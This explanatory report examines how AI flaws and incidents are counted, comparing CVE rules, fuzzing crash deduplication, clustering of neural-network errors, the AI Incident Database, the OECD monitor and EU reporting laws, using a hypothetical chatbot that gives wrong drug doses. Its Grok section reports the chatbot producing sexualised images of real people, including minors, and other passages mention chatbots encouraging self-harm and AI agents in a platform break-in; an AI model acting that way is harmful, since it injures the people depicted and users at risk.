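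### Incidents and problems

Many IT departments keep separate records of incidents and problems, so they don't have to decide immediately whether two failures come from the same flaw. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running computer services, defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality, and a problem as the cause, or possible cause, of one or more incidents.

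If 60 people can't print, the service desk may log 60 incidents and link them all to one problem, a faulty printer driver. Staff can close the incidents once everyone is using another printer, but the problem stays open until somebody replaces the driver.

The drug-dose developer could do the same with its complaints. It might first link all four to one problem because they look alike, then move the leaflet complaint to another problem when engineers find the misprint. The number of incidents would stay at four. This makes mistakes easy to correct, but the engineers still need a way to decide which incidents belong to which problem.

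### How the CVE Program counts vulnerabilities

Computer security has a more explicit rule. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identification number, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. In its first couple of years, the program tried to number every vulnerability separately. According to a post on the oss-sec mailing list by someone involved, this produced too much inconsistency, and the team often lacked the data to know how many vulnerabilities there were.

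By 2005 the program was grouping bugs by type and by the versions they affected. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), a draft guide to the numbering, works through an invented product with five bugs. Three let an attacker overfill a block of memory, and two let an attacker slip commands into a database. The guide lists several reasonable ways to count them:

| How an analyst splits the bugs | Numbers assigned |
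|---|---|
| Not at all, because they arrived in one report | 1 |
| By type of bug, or by product version | 2 |
| By the input field that the attacker uses | 3 |
| By type and version, as CVE did | 4 |
| Every bug separately | 5 |

The program later changed its main test. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper for the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed asking whether each bug could be fixed independently of the others. It proposed this because security specialists had not agreed on how to define types of vulnerability, and identifying each bug's type took a lot of research. According to the paper, the change would cut processing time by about 10%.

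The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, contain the current version of this test. Organisations that assign CVE numbers should give separate numbers to vulnerabilities that are "Independently Fixable", and a single number if they are unsure. If one bug does damage only when another occurs, the two count as one vulnerability. Products that are vulnerable because they share code get one number, but those that contain the same mistake in separate code should get separate numbers.

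If weights count as code, these rules give a fairly sensible answer for the drug-dose model. The developer's chatbot and the pharmacy's app run on the same weights, so they would share a number. The rival trained its own weights, so its wrong dose would get a separate number, even if both models learned the error from the same page.

This is only an analogy, because the wrong dose would probably never receive a CVE number. The CVE program covers weaknesses that somebody can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, excludes hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour from its policy.

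### How far crash counts depart from bug counts

Software testers have measured how inaccurate a rule for grouping failures can be. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records which ones crash it. One bug may cause thousands of crashes, so the tool has to group them. One method compares code coverage, meaning which parts of the program ran. Another compares stack traces, which list the functions in progress when the program crashed.

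In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) checked both methods on cxxfilt, a small programming utility. They had 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version, all of which a coverage-based tool had classed as unique. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change to its code, and ran every input on all of them. If an input stopped crashing the program after a fix, they attributed the crash to the bug that the fix had removed.

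| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Crashes with "unique" coverage, excluding 98 that no version had fixed | 57,044 |
| Distinct stack traces | 595 |
| Bugs, as judged by fixes | 9 |

Counting by coverage overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000, and counting by stack traces overstated it by a factor of 66. The coverage figure is so high partly because it adds up counts from many separate 24-hour runs, and the tool checked for duplicates only within each run. Even so, *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) also found that coverage tends to overcount, and used stack traces instead.

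Counting bugs by coverage overcounts them because a program can reach the same bug by many routes. Counting by stack trace has this problem too, and it can also miss bugs. One bug in cxxfilt produced 362 different traces. Another appeared in only two inputs, and both inputs had traces that matched crashes from other bugs, so a tool that kept one example of each trace could have discarded both and missed the bug. About 16% of the traces belonged to more than one bug.

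A developer that grouped wrong doses by the text of the answer could both count one flaw as many and merge two flaws into one. The roughly 500 wrong answers given by 20 April would differ in wording, so an overly strict comparison might count hundreds of flaws. With a looser comparison, the developer might group the leaflet complaint with the rest and never find out that the chatbot also relies on misprints.

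The count of nine bugs also depended partly on judgement. Klees and colleagues looked at every code change that stopped a crash and decided whether it fixed one bug or several. They counted one large change as five fixes, and if they had counted it as one, the total would apparently have been five. They call the definition of a distinct bug "a subjective question with no easy answer". They also tested only one program, so the size of the error may be very different in others.

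Four crashes disappeared after changes that had no visible connection to them. Changing a program can hide a bug without removing it, so the researchers compiled each version with extra checks that report many memory errors even when the program doesn't crash. A developer who retrains a model has no equally direct way to check whether a flaw is gone or only hidden.

### Clustering a neural network's mistakes

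Neural networks have no patches of the kind Klees and colleagues used, so some researchers estimate the number of faults from the mistakes themselves. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, did this for networks that classify small images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of animals and vehicles. Their method has five steps:

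1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect every image that it classifies wrongly.
2. Pass these images through a separate network, VGG-16, which describes each one with 512 numbers that reflect features such as shape and colour.
3. Add two more numbers for each image, one for the correct class and one for the class that the network chose.
4. Compress the 514 numbers into far fewer with a method called UMAP, because clusters are hard to find when there are so many dimensions.
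5. Use a clustering method called HDBSCAN to find dense groups of similar mistakes, and count each group as one fault.

The researchers tried several settings for the last two steps and kept those that gave the most compact and clearly separated groups. They applied the method to six combinations of network and image collection and found between 85 and 187 faults in each. One digit-reading network, for example, made 9,270 mistakes, which fell into 85 groups.

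They then tested whether the mistakes in each group came from the same fault. If they did, training the network on some of them should correct the rest. They used two networks that classify photographs and the ten largest groups of mistakes for each. For each group, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the group's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times per group and averaged the results.

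| Network | Mistakes corrected in the same group | Mistakes corrected in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer ConvNet | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

The groups seem to contain related mistakes, since retraining corrected more than twice as many in the same group as in the others. But it corrected over a quarter of the mistakes that were supposed to have different causes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault may partly repair related ones. Some of these corrections may also come from retraining in general, because a retrained network can get a borderline image right by chance.

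The test is weaker evidence for a common cause than it first appears. Images in a group look alike, and the network has usually confused the same two classes, so extra training on some of them would probably help with the rest whatever had caused the mistakes. The method also groups mistakes largely by their inputs and symptoms, because VGG-16 represents the images rather than what happens inside the network that misclassified them.

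The number of groups also depends on the method's settings. The method drops mistakes that belong to no group, though a rare flaw could cause such mistakes. The retraining test covered only the largest groups and only two of the networks.

Researchers still use the approach, and *CAFD* (2026) uses it to count the faults in other image classifiers. A stricter test of such methods is to add known causes of failure to the images and see whether the clusters recover them. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) uses failures of this kind.

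A developer could similarly cluster a chatbot's wrong answers by the meaning of the question and the answer. That might be a good way to sort 500 complaints for review. But it would probably put the errors about the two drugs in separate clusters, even though one web page caused both, so the number of clusters would be a poor estimate of the number of causes.

### When the choice of repair decides the count

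The same-fix test works well for ordinary code because a patch usually covers a definite set of inputs. Klees and colleagues give the example of a program that fails when an input is too long. A length check stops the failure for every overlong input and doesn't affect unrelated bugs.

The four complaints about the chatbot have no such obvious patch. The developer could try several repairs, and each would probably resolve a different set:

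| Repair | Complaints it would probably resolve |
|---|---|
| An instruction to refer every question about doses to a pharmacist | All four |
| A filter that blocks the wrong figure for the first drug | English, Spanish and leaflet |
| A new model trained without the faulty page | English, Spanish and second drug |
| Further training on the first drug's correct dose, in English | English, and perhaps Spanish |

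If the developer adds the instruction, it can say that the model had one flaw. If it starts with the filter, the problem with the second drug remains and needs another repair, which makes two flaws. Training a new model without the page also gives two flaws, but leaves the leaflet complaint to repair instead. The filter and the retraining therefore group the complaints differently.

One possible answer is that only the repairs the developer could make should matter, not the one it chooses. The CVE Program has understood its test this way. An earlier version of its rules, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that bugs are independently fixable if the vendor could fix them separately, even if it doesn't.

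For a model, that answer creates the opposite problem. The developer could write a separate filter for each of the 671 wrong answers, each blocking one exact reply to one exact question. Every wrong answer would then be independently fixable, so the chatbot would have 671 flaws. Klees and colleagues partly guard against an overly broad fix by requiring it to be suitably "minimal". The smallest sensible patch is often clear from a program's code, but for a model there may always be a narrower repair.

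Repairs to a model may also be partial. The 61 or so wrong answers that came after the new prompt could have come from what remained of the old flaw, or from a second flaw that the first had hidden, such as a tendency to ignore instructions in long conversations. When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules allow an organisation to assign a new number to what is left or keep the old one.

In the image experiments, training on one group of mistakes corrected an average of 28% to 30% of the mistakes in other groups. Whether two groups count as the same flaw therefore depends on the threshold for merging them. An analyst who merged groups whenever repairing one corrected at least a quarter of the other would typically merge them, but not if the threshold were half.

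Further training can also create failures. After learning the correct doses, the chatbot might begin to refuse harmless questions about medicines, or give a wrong dose of a third drug that it used to get right. No complaint from April would match these failures, so a test based on what the repair resolves could not classify them. It seems reasonable to record them as a new flaw and link it to the repair, so that the developer can see that its fix caused harm.

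Chance makes it hard even to tell which failures a repair has resolved. If a program crashes on an input before a patch, running it once on the same input afterwards is usually enough to show whether the patch worked. But suppose the chatbot gets the dose wrong in 1 of every 100 answers about the drug, and the developer attempts a repair that has no effect. If the developer then repeated the 500 questions that had produced wrong doses, about 495 of the answers would be right, and the developer might conclude that the repair had fixed almost everything.

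By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 correct answers in a row to show that the error rate for one question had fallen below 1 in 100, or 150,000 for all 500 questions. It could pool similar questions and collect far fewer answers, but then it would be assuming that those questions share a flaw, which is what it wanted to find out.

Because of these difficulties, "same fix" cannot reveal how many flaws a model has in the way that patches revealed nine bugs in cxxfilt. It may still work as a rule if the developer names the repair in advance. For instance, the developer could decide that two wrong answers have the same flaw if removing one document from the training data and retraining would bring both below a stated error rate. Two engineers following that rule would usually reach the same count, though the test might be too expensive for a large model. A developer that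 could choose the repair after seeing the complaints would have an incentive to choose a broad one, so that it could report one flaw instead of four.

### A useful rule without a natural boundary

The CVE Program has worked for decades without a natural definition of what counts as one vulnerability. MITRE's 2005 guide says that its rules do not always follow "natural" logic and still sometimes require a judgement call. The program mainly needs different people to use the same number for the same thing, and a somewhat arbitrary rule can achieve this if everyone follows it.

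The same could be true of flaws in models, if the rule suits its purpose. The engineers repairing the chatbot would want to group the errors about both drugs together, because one faulty page explains them. Someone writing a warning to patients would separate them, since people who take one drug may not take the other. Neither grouping is wrong, and the developer can keep both if it stores each complaint separately.

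However, a count that depends on a convention is easy to misread. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that growth in the catalogue should not automatically cause alarm. More organisations now report vulnerabilities, so part of the growth reflects better reporting. Comparing different years is also risky because the program doesn't apply new counting rules to old numbers, so a bug that shared a number in 2005 might get its own if it were reported today.

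Grouping complaints when in doubt, as the CVE rules recommend for bugs that may not be independently fixable, can also be risky for a medical chatbot. If the developer grouped the leaflet complaint with the others and closed them all after removing the faulty page, the chatbot would still rely on misprints. Splitting too readily mostly wastes engineers' time. The CVE rules let organisations merge or split CVE numbers later, which limits the damage from either mistake as long as somebody reviews the record.

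### What flaw reports record

Matching two reports to the same flaw requires more information than that both involve a wrong answer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Developers told the researchers that to repair a flaw they need the model, its version, the way the person reached it (such as a website, another company's app or a direct connection) and the person's location. Most of the systems recorded only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

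These details help with several of the tests. If the wrong dose appears on the developer's website and in the pharmacy's app, which have different prompts, the flaw is probably in the weights. If it appears only on the website, the developer should look first at that product's prompt and software. A complaint about a model trained after engineers removed the faulty page probably has a different origin, even if the dose is identical.

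FLARE-AI is an online form that collects this kind of information. It has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and the answers to early questions determine which later ones appear. The form starts with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. A third question identifies cases that involve child sexual abuse material, and the form directs those cases to the proper authorities.

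Longpre and colleagues define flaws broadly, as conditions "or behaviors" that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A patient can therefore report a wrong dose without knowing its cause. This makes reporting easier, but most reports will describe symptoms, so the recipient will have to investigate whether two reports share a cause.

The form produces a report in a standard, computer-readable format that the person can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence, in the systems they surveyed, that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. A single report sent to both the drug-dose developer and its rival could alert both to the wrong dose.

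FLARE-AI could also create duplicates. It doesn't keep a central store of reports, so the organisations that receive them have to identify the matches. Five organisations might each open a record from one submission, and anyone who later combined their databases would have to recognise that all five records describe the same complaint. Two anonymous reports might come from two patients or from one patient who wrote twice.

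Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the system speeds up the handling of reports in practice. They also plan to extend it to flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which may be why the drug-dose developer's model and its rival's gave the same wrong dose.

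## How do public incident databases count repeated failures?

Editors of public incident databases usually have only news stories, court papers and company statements, so they group failures by what those sources describe. Developers can also run tests to help work out whether two complaints come from the same flaw.

### From source to record in the AI Incident Database

AIID editors first enter a source, such as a news article or court filing, as a report, then look for an existing record of the same event. If they find one, they attach the report to it. If not, and the event qualifies, they create a new incident ID, the database's numbered summary of one event or connected episode. For example, The Guardian's *Elon Musk's Grok AI generates images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) is report 6787, one of 29 reports attached to incident 1329.

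Later developments normally stay in the same record. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, its notice becomes another report or a response, not a second incident.

A separate event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm can be a variant of an earlier incident. If the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two as "related" incidents instead.

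McGregor and colleagues introduced variants in 2022 because they expected repeated failures to overwhelm the editors. In their example, the database had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using face recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but the editors were waiting for a known misidentification before recording an incident. If somebody then reported every misidentification, an editor would have to process each new record, and each would need further work to investigate and classify. With variants, the first misidentification would be an incident and the rest could be filed under it, because the system, its goals, the technical failing, the harm and the people harmed would all be the same.

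The 2022 proposal also gave variants their own numbers so that people could cite a single event. AIID:1329.2 would mean variant 2 of incident 1329 in the AIID, and another country's database could use its own prefix.

This saves labour, but it makes the number of incident IDs a poor measure of how often a system fails. A system with one known error and a system with a thousand nearly identical ones could each have one ID.

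Editors can also choose to create a new incident instead of a variant if merging the events would hide who was involved, where they happened, how institutions responded or why they mattered historically. This discretion makes the archive more useful to readers, but two careful editors could reach different totals from the same sources.

### Campaigns and the events inside them

The October 2026 edition of the guide clarified that editors may create separate records for a larger episode and an event within it that is notable in itself, if both records are useful and the sources support both. For example, a disinformation campaign and a fake video from it could have separate incident IDs, provided the video has distinguishing features such as its own date, victim or consequences. The same report can support both records, which the editor links. Atherton and McGregor add that editors should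 not create a separate record for every post, image or target merely to increase the number of records.

Adding up incident IDs therefore counts some events twice, once alone and once as part of a campaign. Under the same rule, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would probably count as one incident, although METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 AI agents took part.

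Journalists or regulators have sometimes already grouped the events before a database editor records them. Paeth and colleagues note that reporters may merge events into a larger story and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them. They also cite an AIID record that covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. That record counts as one incident, as does a record of a single collision.

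### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is xAI's chatbot, built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of real people and asking Grok to undress them or put them in a bikini. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. Some of the images showed children.

According to FindLaw, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok's tools created over 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that involved minors. The estimate works out to an average of more than 11,000 images an hour. Bloomberg reported another analysis that found thousands an hour over one day.

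The AI Incident Database records Grok's sexualised images of adults and minors mainly under *Incident 1329*, which covers images posted in replies on X. The incident has a single date, 25 December 2025. Its 29 reports include news of the first images, Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok, California opening an investigation, and lawsuits by two women depicted in the images. One report describes the stand-alone Grok app, so the record covers more than the replies on X named in its title.

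The AI Incident Database's *xAI* page shows at least six other records about sexual images made with Grok:

| Incident ID | What it covers | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1329 | Sexualised images in replies on X | 29 |
| 1165 | Nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift from Grok's image tool | 3 |
| 1385 | Images of Renée Good after her killing in Minneapolis | 1 |
| 1511 | Attempts to reveal people in redacted photographs from the Epstein files | 1 |
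| 1562 | A Pennsylvania man's alleged use of Grok to make child abuse images | 2 |
| 1619 | An Arkansas photographer's alleged use of clients' photographs | 4 |
| 1826 | A Rhode Island sports instructor's alleged use of Grok and another tool | 3 |

The AI Incident Database sometimes gives an event its own ID even though it is part of a larger incident. An editor's note in *Incident 1385*, the record for Renée Good, identifies it as part of incident 1329, and both records cite the same Mother Jones article. The separate record helps someone studying how people used Grok after the killing find this case, but a total that includes both IDs counts it twice.

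The other records have clearer reasons to be separate. The AI Incident Database's *Abuse survivors* page for incident 1511 describes how the investigative group Bellingcat reviewed 31 requests to "unblur" or identify people in the Epstein photographs. Grok allegedly produced images for 27 of them. These requests differed from ones to undress someone in an ordinary photograph, so the safeguards may have failed for a different reason. The cases in Pennsylvania, Arkansas and Rhode Island each have their own alleged offender and victims.

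Incident 1329 lists no variants, although many of the 3 million images might meet the definition. Indexing them all would be pointless. Incident 1329 may represent millions of images and incident 1385 concerns the images of one woman, but each adds one to the total.

### How the OECD groups news stories

The OECD's monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, relies on software where the AIID relies on editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

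1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event".
2. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. They check the event's summary first, then the individual articles.
3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and adds details such as the type of harm and the country.
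4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If none fits, the monitor creates a new entry.

The software runs daily and processes events from one to four days earlier. It keeps adding articles to an entry for four days after the event, which usually captures the peak of coverage. The OECD warns that later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

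Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that a patient followed the drug-dose chatbot's advice and fell ill. Stories in other newspapers on Tuesday and Wednesday would probably go into the same entry. If the patient sued three weeks later, coverage of the lawsuit might form a new event. The fourth step could still connect that event to the old entry, but only if the model matched the two.

This description was current in September 2025, and the OECD may have changed the models or the window since then. Its Grok entries from 2026 show the splitting it warned about, with at least 12 entries dated from 2 January to 16 August.

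Several of the 12 entries cover reactions to the images. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026), dated 8 January, includes Indonesia's decision to block Grok. The most recent entry, the OECD's *Lawsuit Against xAI Over Grok AI's Role in Generating Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), covers lawsuits by a woman and three teenagers. The AIID includes the Indonesian block as one of the reports in incident 1329.

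The four-day window cannot explain all the splitting, since some entries are only a day apart. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry* (2026) is dated 2 January, and its *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) is dated 3 January. Both mention sexualised images of minors on X and the international reaction. The window was still open, so the software either classified these as different events or failed to detect the match.

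Two more entries are dated 3 February. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026) covers an investigation by Britain's privacy regulator, and an AIID editor would probably attach this entry to the existing incident. There is a stronger case for treating the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) as separate, because it covers a finding by Reuters that Grok was still producing the images after X and xAI had introduced new restrictions. If those restrictions had fixed the original failure, the later images could count as a new one, but they may equally show that the original failure never stopped.

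The monitor can also merge incidents that the AIID separates. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026) combines the sexualised images with attempts to unblur protected pictures of abuse survivors, which have their own AIID record. So there is no fixed ratio for converting one database's total into the other's.

### What a rise in the yearly total can show

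Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on trends in AI, includes the number of AIID incidents in each year. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the figures for 2012 to 2025. It warns that the database probably undercounts incidents, especially where there is less media coverage. Editors also add incidents to past years, so the totals can change after the AI Index publishes them.

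A database's total rises when editors record more incidents from public sources. This may be because AI systems are causing more harm, but it may also be because more people use them, journalists write about them more often, or editors split events more finely. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and test how far database counts depart from the underlying harm.

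One study searched two public incident databases for records of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It then estimated the actual number of such conversations from surveys, web traffic and figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
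| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD entries, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The OECD count falls sharply in the third row because most of the 77 entries were duplicates or general stories about how chatbots respond to people at risk. Of the 12 AIID incidents from 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three described safety tests, and three summarised wider problems.

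Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 AIID incidents represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, compared with two for 2024. Two of the broad summaries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

The estimate of actual conversations is uncertain because it assumes that ChatGPT's figures apply to other companies' chatbots. But actual growth would have to be far higher than estimated to come close to the growth in OECD entries, so the comparison is good evidence that a large rise in records can accompany a much smaller rise in harm. The AIID had only two matches in 2024, so a few records could greatly change its sixfold increase.

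The mix of incidents has also changed. MIT publishes classifications of every AIID incident, made by a language model. Between 2021 and 2025, the share caused intentionally grew each year, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents. A rising total may therefore mostly reflect scams and deepfakes, so someone interested in flaws like the wrong drug dose would need to count those flaws separately.

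Press coverage also affects the OECD's numbers. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related news events stayed stable. This would be expected if the monitor were mainly tracking the growth of AI news, though wider use of AI could increase both incidents and news. Another OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, compares the shares of coverage that 14 themes receive, which is a more cautious use of the data as evidence of what the media report.

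Merging rules can change a yearly total even when the harm is the same. The 13 injuries in the drug-dose example would add 13 to the total if AIID editors gave each its own incident ID, but only one if they recorded one incident and 12 variants. The date used can also change the year in which an incident is counted. In a series based on incident date, all of incident 1329 counts towards 2025, even though most of the period in the 3-million-image estimate fell in January 2026.

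Late additions tend to make the most recent year's total look too low. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026), about the Arkansas photographer, has an incident date of 22 April 2026, but editors created the record on 6 August, so a count of April's incidents made in July would have missed it. Comparing this year's incomplete total with last year's more complete one could hide a real increase.

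Counts for individual companies can also change when AIID editors find that two names in the database refer to the same company and merge them. The surviving name's count may jump although nothing new has happened. Atherton and McGregor recommend that researchers record the date they downloaded the data.

They also warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. A company may have a high count because it sells many products or because journalists watch it closely. In the drug-dose example, two developers released the same flawed chatbot, but the expected number of injuries was about 13 for the larger developer and about 0.01 for the smaller. Only the larger developer is likely to appear in either database, so its appearance there would not show that its model is less safe.

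### Scoring the drug-dose chatbot

How many records the drug-dose chatbot would produce depends mainly on what becomes public:

| What becomes public | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| One injury, in ten newspapers within two days | 1 incident with up to 10 reports | Probably 1 entry |
| Three injuries, each reported a month apart | 1 incident and 2 variants, or 3 incidents | Up to 3 entries |
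| One injury in April, the withdrawal in July and a lawsuit in September | 1 incident, with the later news attached | Up to 3 entries |
| One investigation that identifies all 13 patients | 1 incident, perhaps with extra records for some patients | Probably 1 entry |
| A study that estimates 671 wrong answers but finds no injured patient | Probably an issue | Perhaps 1 hazard |

Every row has the same flaw and the same number of people harmed. The first row may be the most realistic, because patients might never connect their illness with the chatbot, and the developer received no complaint for 50 days.

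In the third row, the AIID result depends on how much detail the sources give about the cause. An editor could reasonably make the second patient's case a variant if the report included the chatbot's name and the same wrong dose. If the report mentioned only bad medical advice from "an AI app", the editor could not establish that the system was the same, and the database would have two incidents for one flaw, perhaps with no link between them.

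Even with a precise report, editors could disagree about the count if the second patient had used the pharmacy's app, which runs on the same model with a different prompt. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its interface, data and operators. An editor who applied that definition strictly might treat the chatbot and the app as different systems and record two related incidents, while one who focused on the model would record one incident and one variant.

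## When do reporting laws treat repeated failures as one incident?

A company that has to report its own failures can usually learn more about their causes than a database editor can, so a reporting law can tell it to group them by cause. The EU's rules for financial firms have the clearest instruction of this kind. Under Article 8(2) of the European Commission's detailed rules for DORA, a firm must treat minor incidents as one major incident if:

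- they have occurred at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- they meet the test for a major incident when taken together

Firms have to look for such recurring incidents every month, though microenterprises and certain other firms are exempt. The Commission justifies the rule by saying that repeated small failures with a similar cause can be a sign of serious weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risks.

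DORA requires firms to report major incidents but not minor ones. Ten minor failures that would each go unreported may have to be reported when counted as one incident, so merging them can give the regulator information it would not otherwise get. The merging rule does not let a firm combine failures that are each major on their own.

### Applying DORA's rule to the drug-dose chatbot

DORA covers only financial firms, but suppose a health regulator copied its rule and treated medical advice as a critical service. To count as major under DORA, an incident must affect a critical service and either pass at least two thresholds or involve a malicious break-in that could lead to data losses. Suppose too that each injury costs the developer €20,000 in compensation, the patients live in several EU countries, and no newspaper has covered the story.

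| Threshold | One injury | All 13 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of users affected, or more than 100,000 | No | No |
| Damage to reputation, such as repeated complaints from different clients | No | Yes |
| Duration above 24 hours | Arguable | Arguable |
| Impact in at least two EU countries | No | Yes |
| Cost to the firm above €100,000 | No (€20,000) | Yes (€260,000) |

Whether each injury passes the duration threshold is arguable, because a harmful answer takes seconds to give, but the flaw behind it stays until somebody removes it. Even if every injury passed, none would be a major incident alone. Together, the injuries pass at least three thresholds, happened within four months and came from the same flaw, so they would count as one major incident. Two injuries might have been enough if patients in different countries had both complained.

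In the monthly check, the firm can only combine incidents it has noticed. This developer heard nothing until 20 April, so its first useful check would come at the end of that month, after about 12 of the 13 expected injuries would have happened.

The result changes if the engineers cannot work out why the model gives the wrong dose. The word "apparent" suggests that a firm doesn't have to prove that the causes match, and a regulator could reasonably argue that identical wrong doses have the same apparent cause. But the developer could answer that it has found no cause. If the regulator accepted this, there would be 13 minor incidents and no report. Firms that investigated their failures thoroughly would then have more to report than firms that did not.

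The rule also fails if the injuries are too far apart. Suppose the chatbot stayed in service and the only two known injuries occurred on 6 March and 6 October. The same flaw caused both, but the rule would not treat them as one incident because they are seven months apart. This is more likely with a less popular product, because the injuries it causes are further apart.

A third injury can make the six-month window ambiguous. If patients fell ill in March, August and the following January, consecutive injuries would be within six months of each other, but the first and last would be ten months apart. Article 8(2) does not specify whether all three belong to one incident.

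Another gap in the rule is that it combines only incidents that are not major by themselves. If one of the 13 injuries became a major incident on its own, perhaps because it led to a costly lawsuit and heavy press coverage, the developer would have to report it, but the other 12 together would need to pass the test without it.

### The cybersecurity rule counts the company's losses

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, has a similar rule for cloud companies, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital services. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces the rule from Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. The first two conditions match DORA's, requiring at least two incidents within six months with the same apparent root cause. The third is narrower, because the incidents must together meet the regulation's test for financial loss, which is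 a direct loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower.

Losses to customers do not count unless they become losses to the company. Suppose an online marketplace's shopping assistant makes the same mistake with 10,000 customers and costs each €100. The customers have lost €1 million, but if the marketplace refunds nobody, its own direct loss may be close to nothing, and the rule would not treat the failures as one incident. DORA's test is better suited to a flaw that harms many people slightly, because it also takes into account the number of clients affected and their complaints.

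The drug-dose injuries would cost their developer €260,000, which would meet the financial test only if the developer's turnover was below €5.2 million. However, the same regulation treats an incident that causes considerable damage to someone's health as significant whatever the financial loss, so the recurrence rule matters mainly for failures that cost money.

### How the EU AI Act counts

The AI Act has no equivalent rule. It requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, which it defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health or certain other kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident" itself, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains some of the other terms.

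If the drug-dose chatbot were a high-risk system, the definition could support two counts. The draft defines a malfunction as any function of the system that does not perform as intended. The flaw in the weights arguably fits, so it could be one malfunction that led to 13 injuries. But the draft's test for causation is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. An investigator would have to apply that test to each patient separately, so 13 serious incidents is also a natural reading.

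The draft has no rule for grouping repeated failures, and its examples don't make clear how to count them. They include misclassifications, which happen one at a time, and significant drops in accuracy, which can last for months. A cautious provider would therefore probably report each serious injury it learned about.

For violations of fundamental rights, the draft comes closer to treating a pattern as the incident. One death is enough for a serious incident, but an infringement of rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with protected rights "on a large scale". One of the draft's examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A single misidentification would probably not be reportable, but the repeated failures would be.

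One flaw can also lead to several reports when it hurts people in different countries. Providers normally report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the 13 patients lived in six countries, six authorities could each receive reports about one, two or three overdoses. Article 73, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, so the Commission should be able to connect the reports.

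An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes this easier for some systems. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of to national authorities. Staff there could see all 13 injuries together, but the regulation does not specify whether the company should report them as one incident.

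### Widespread infringements

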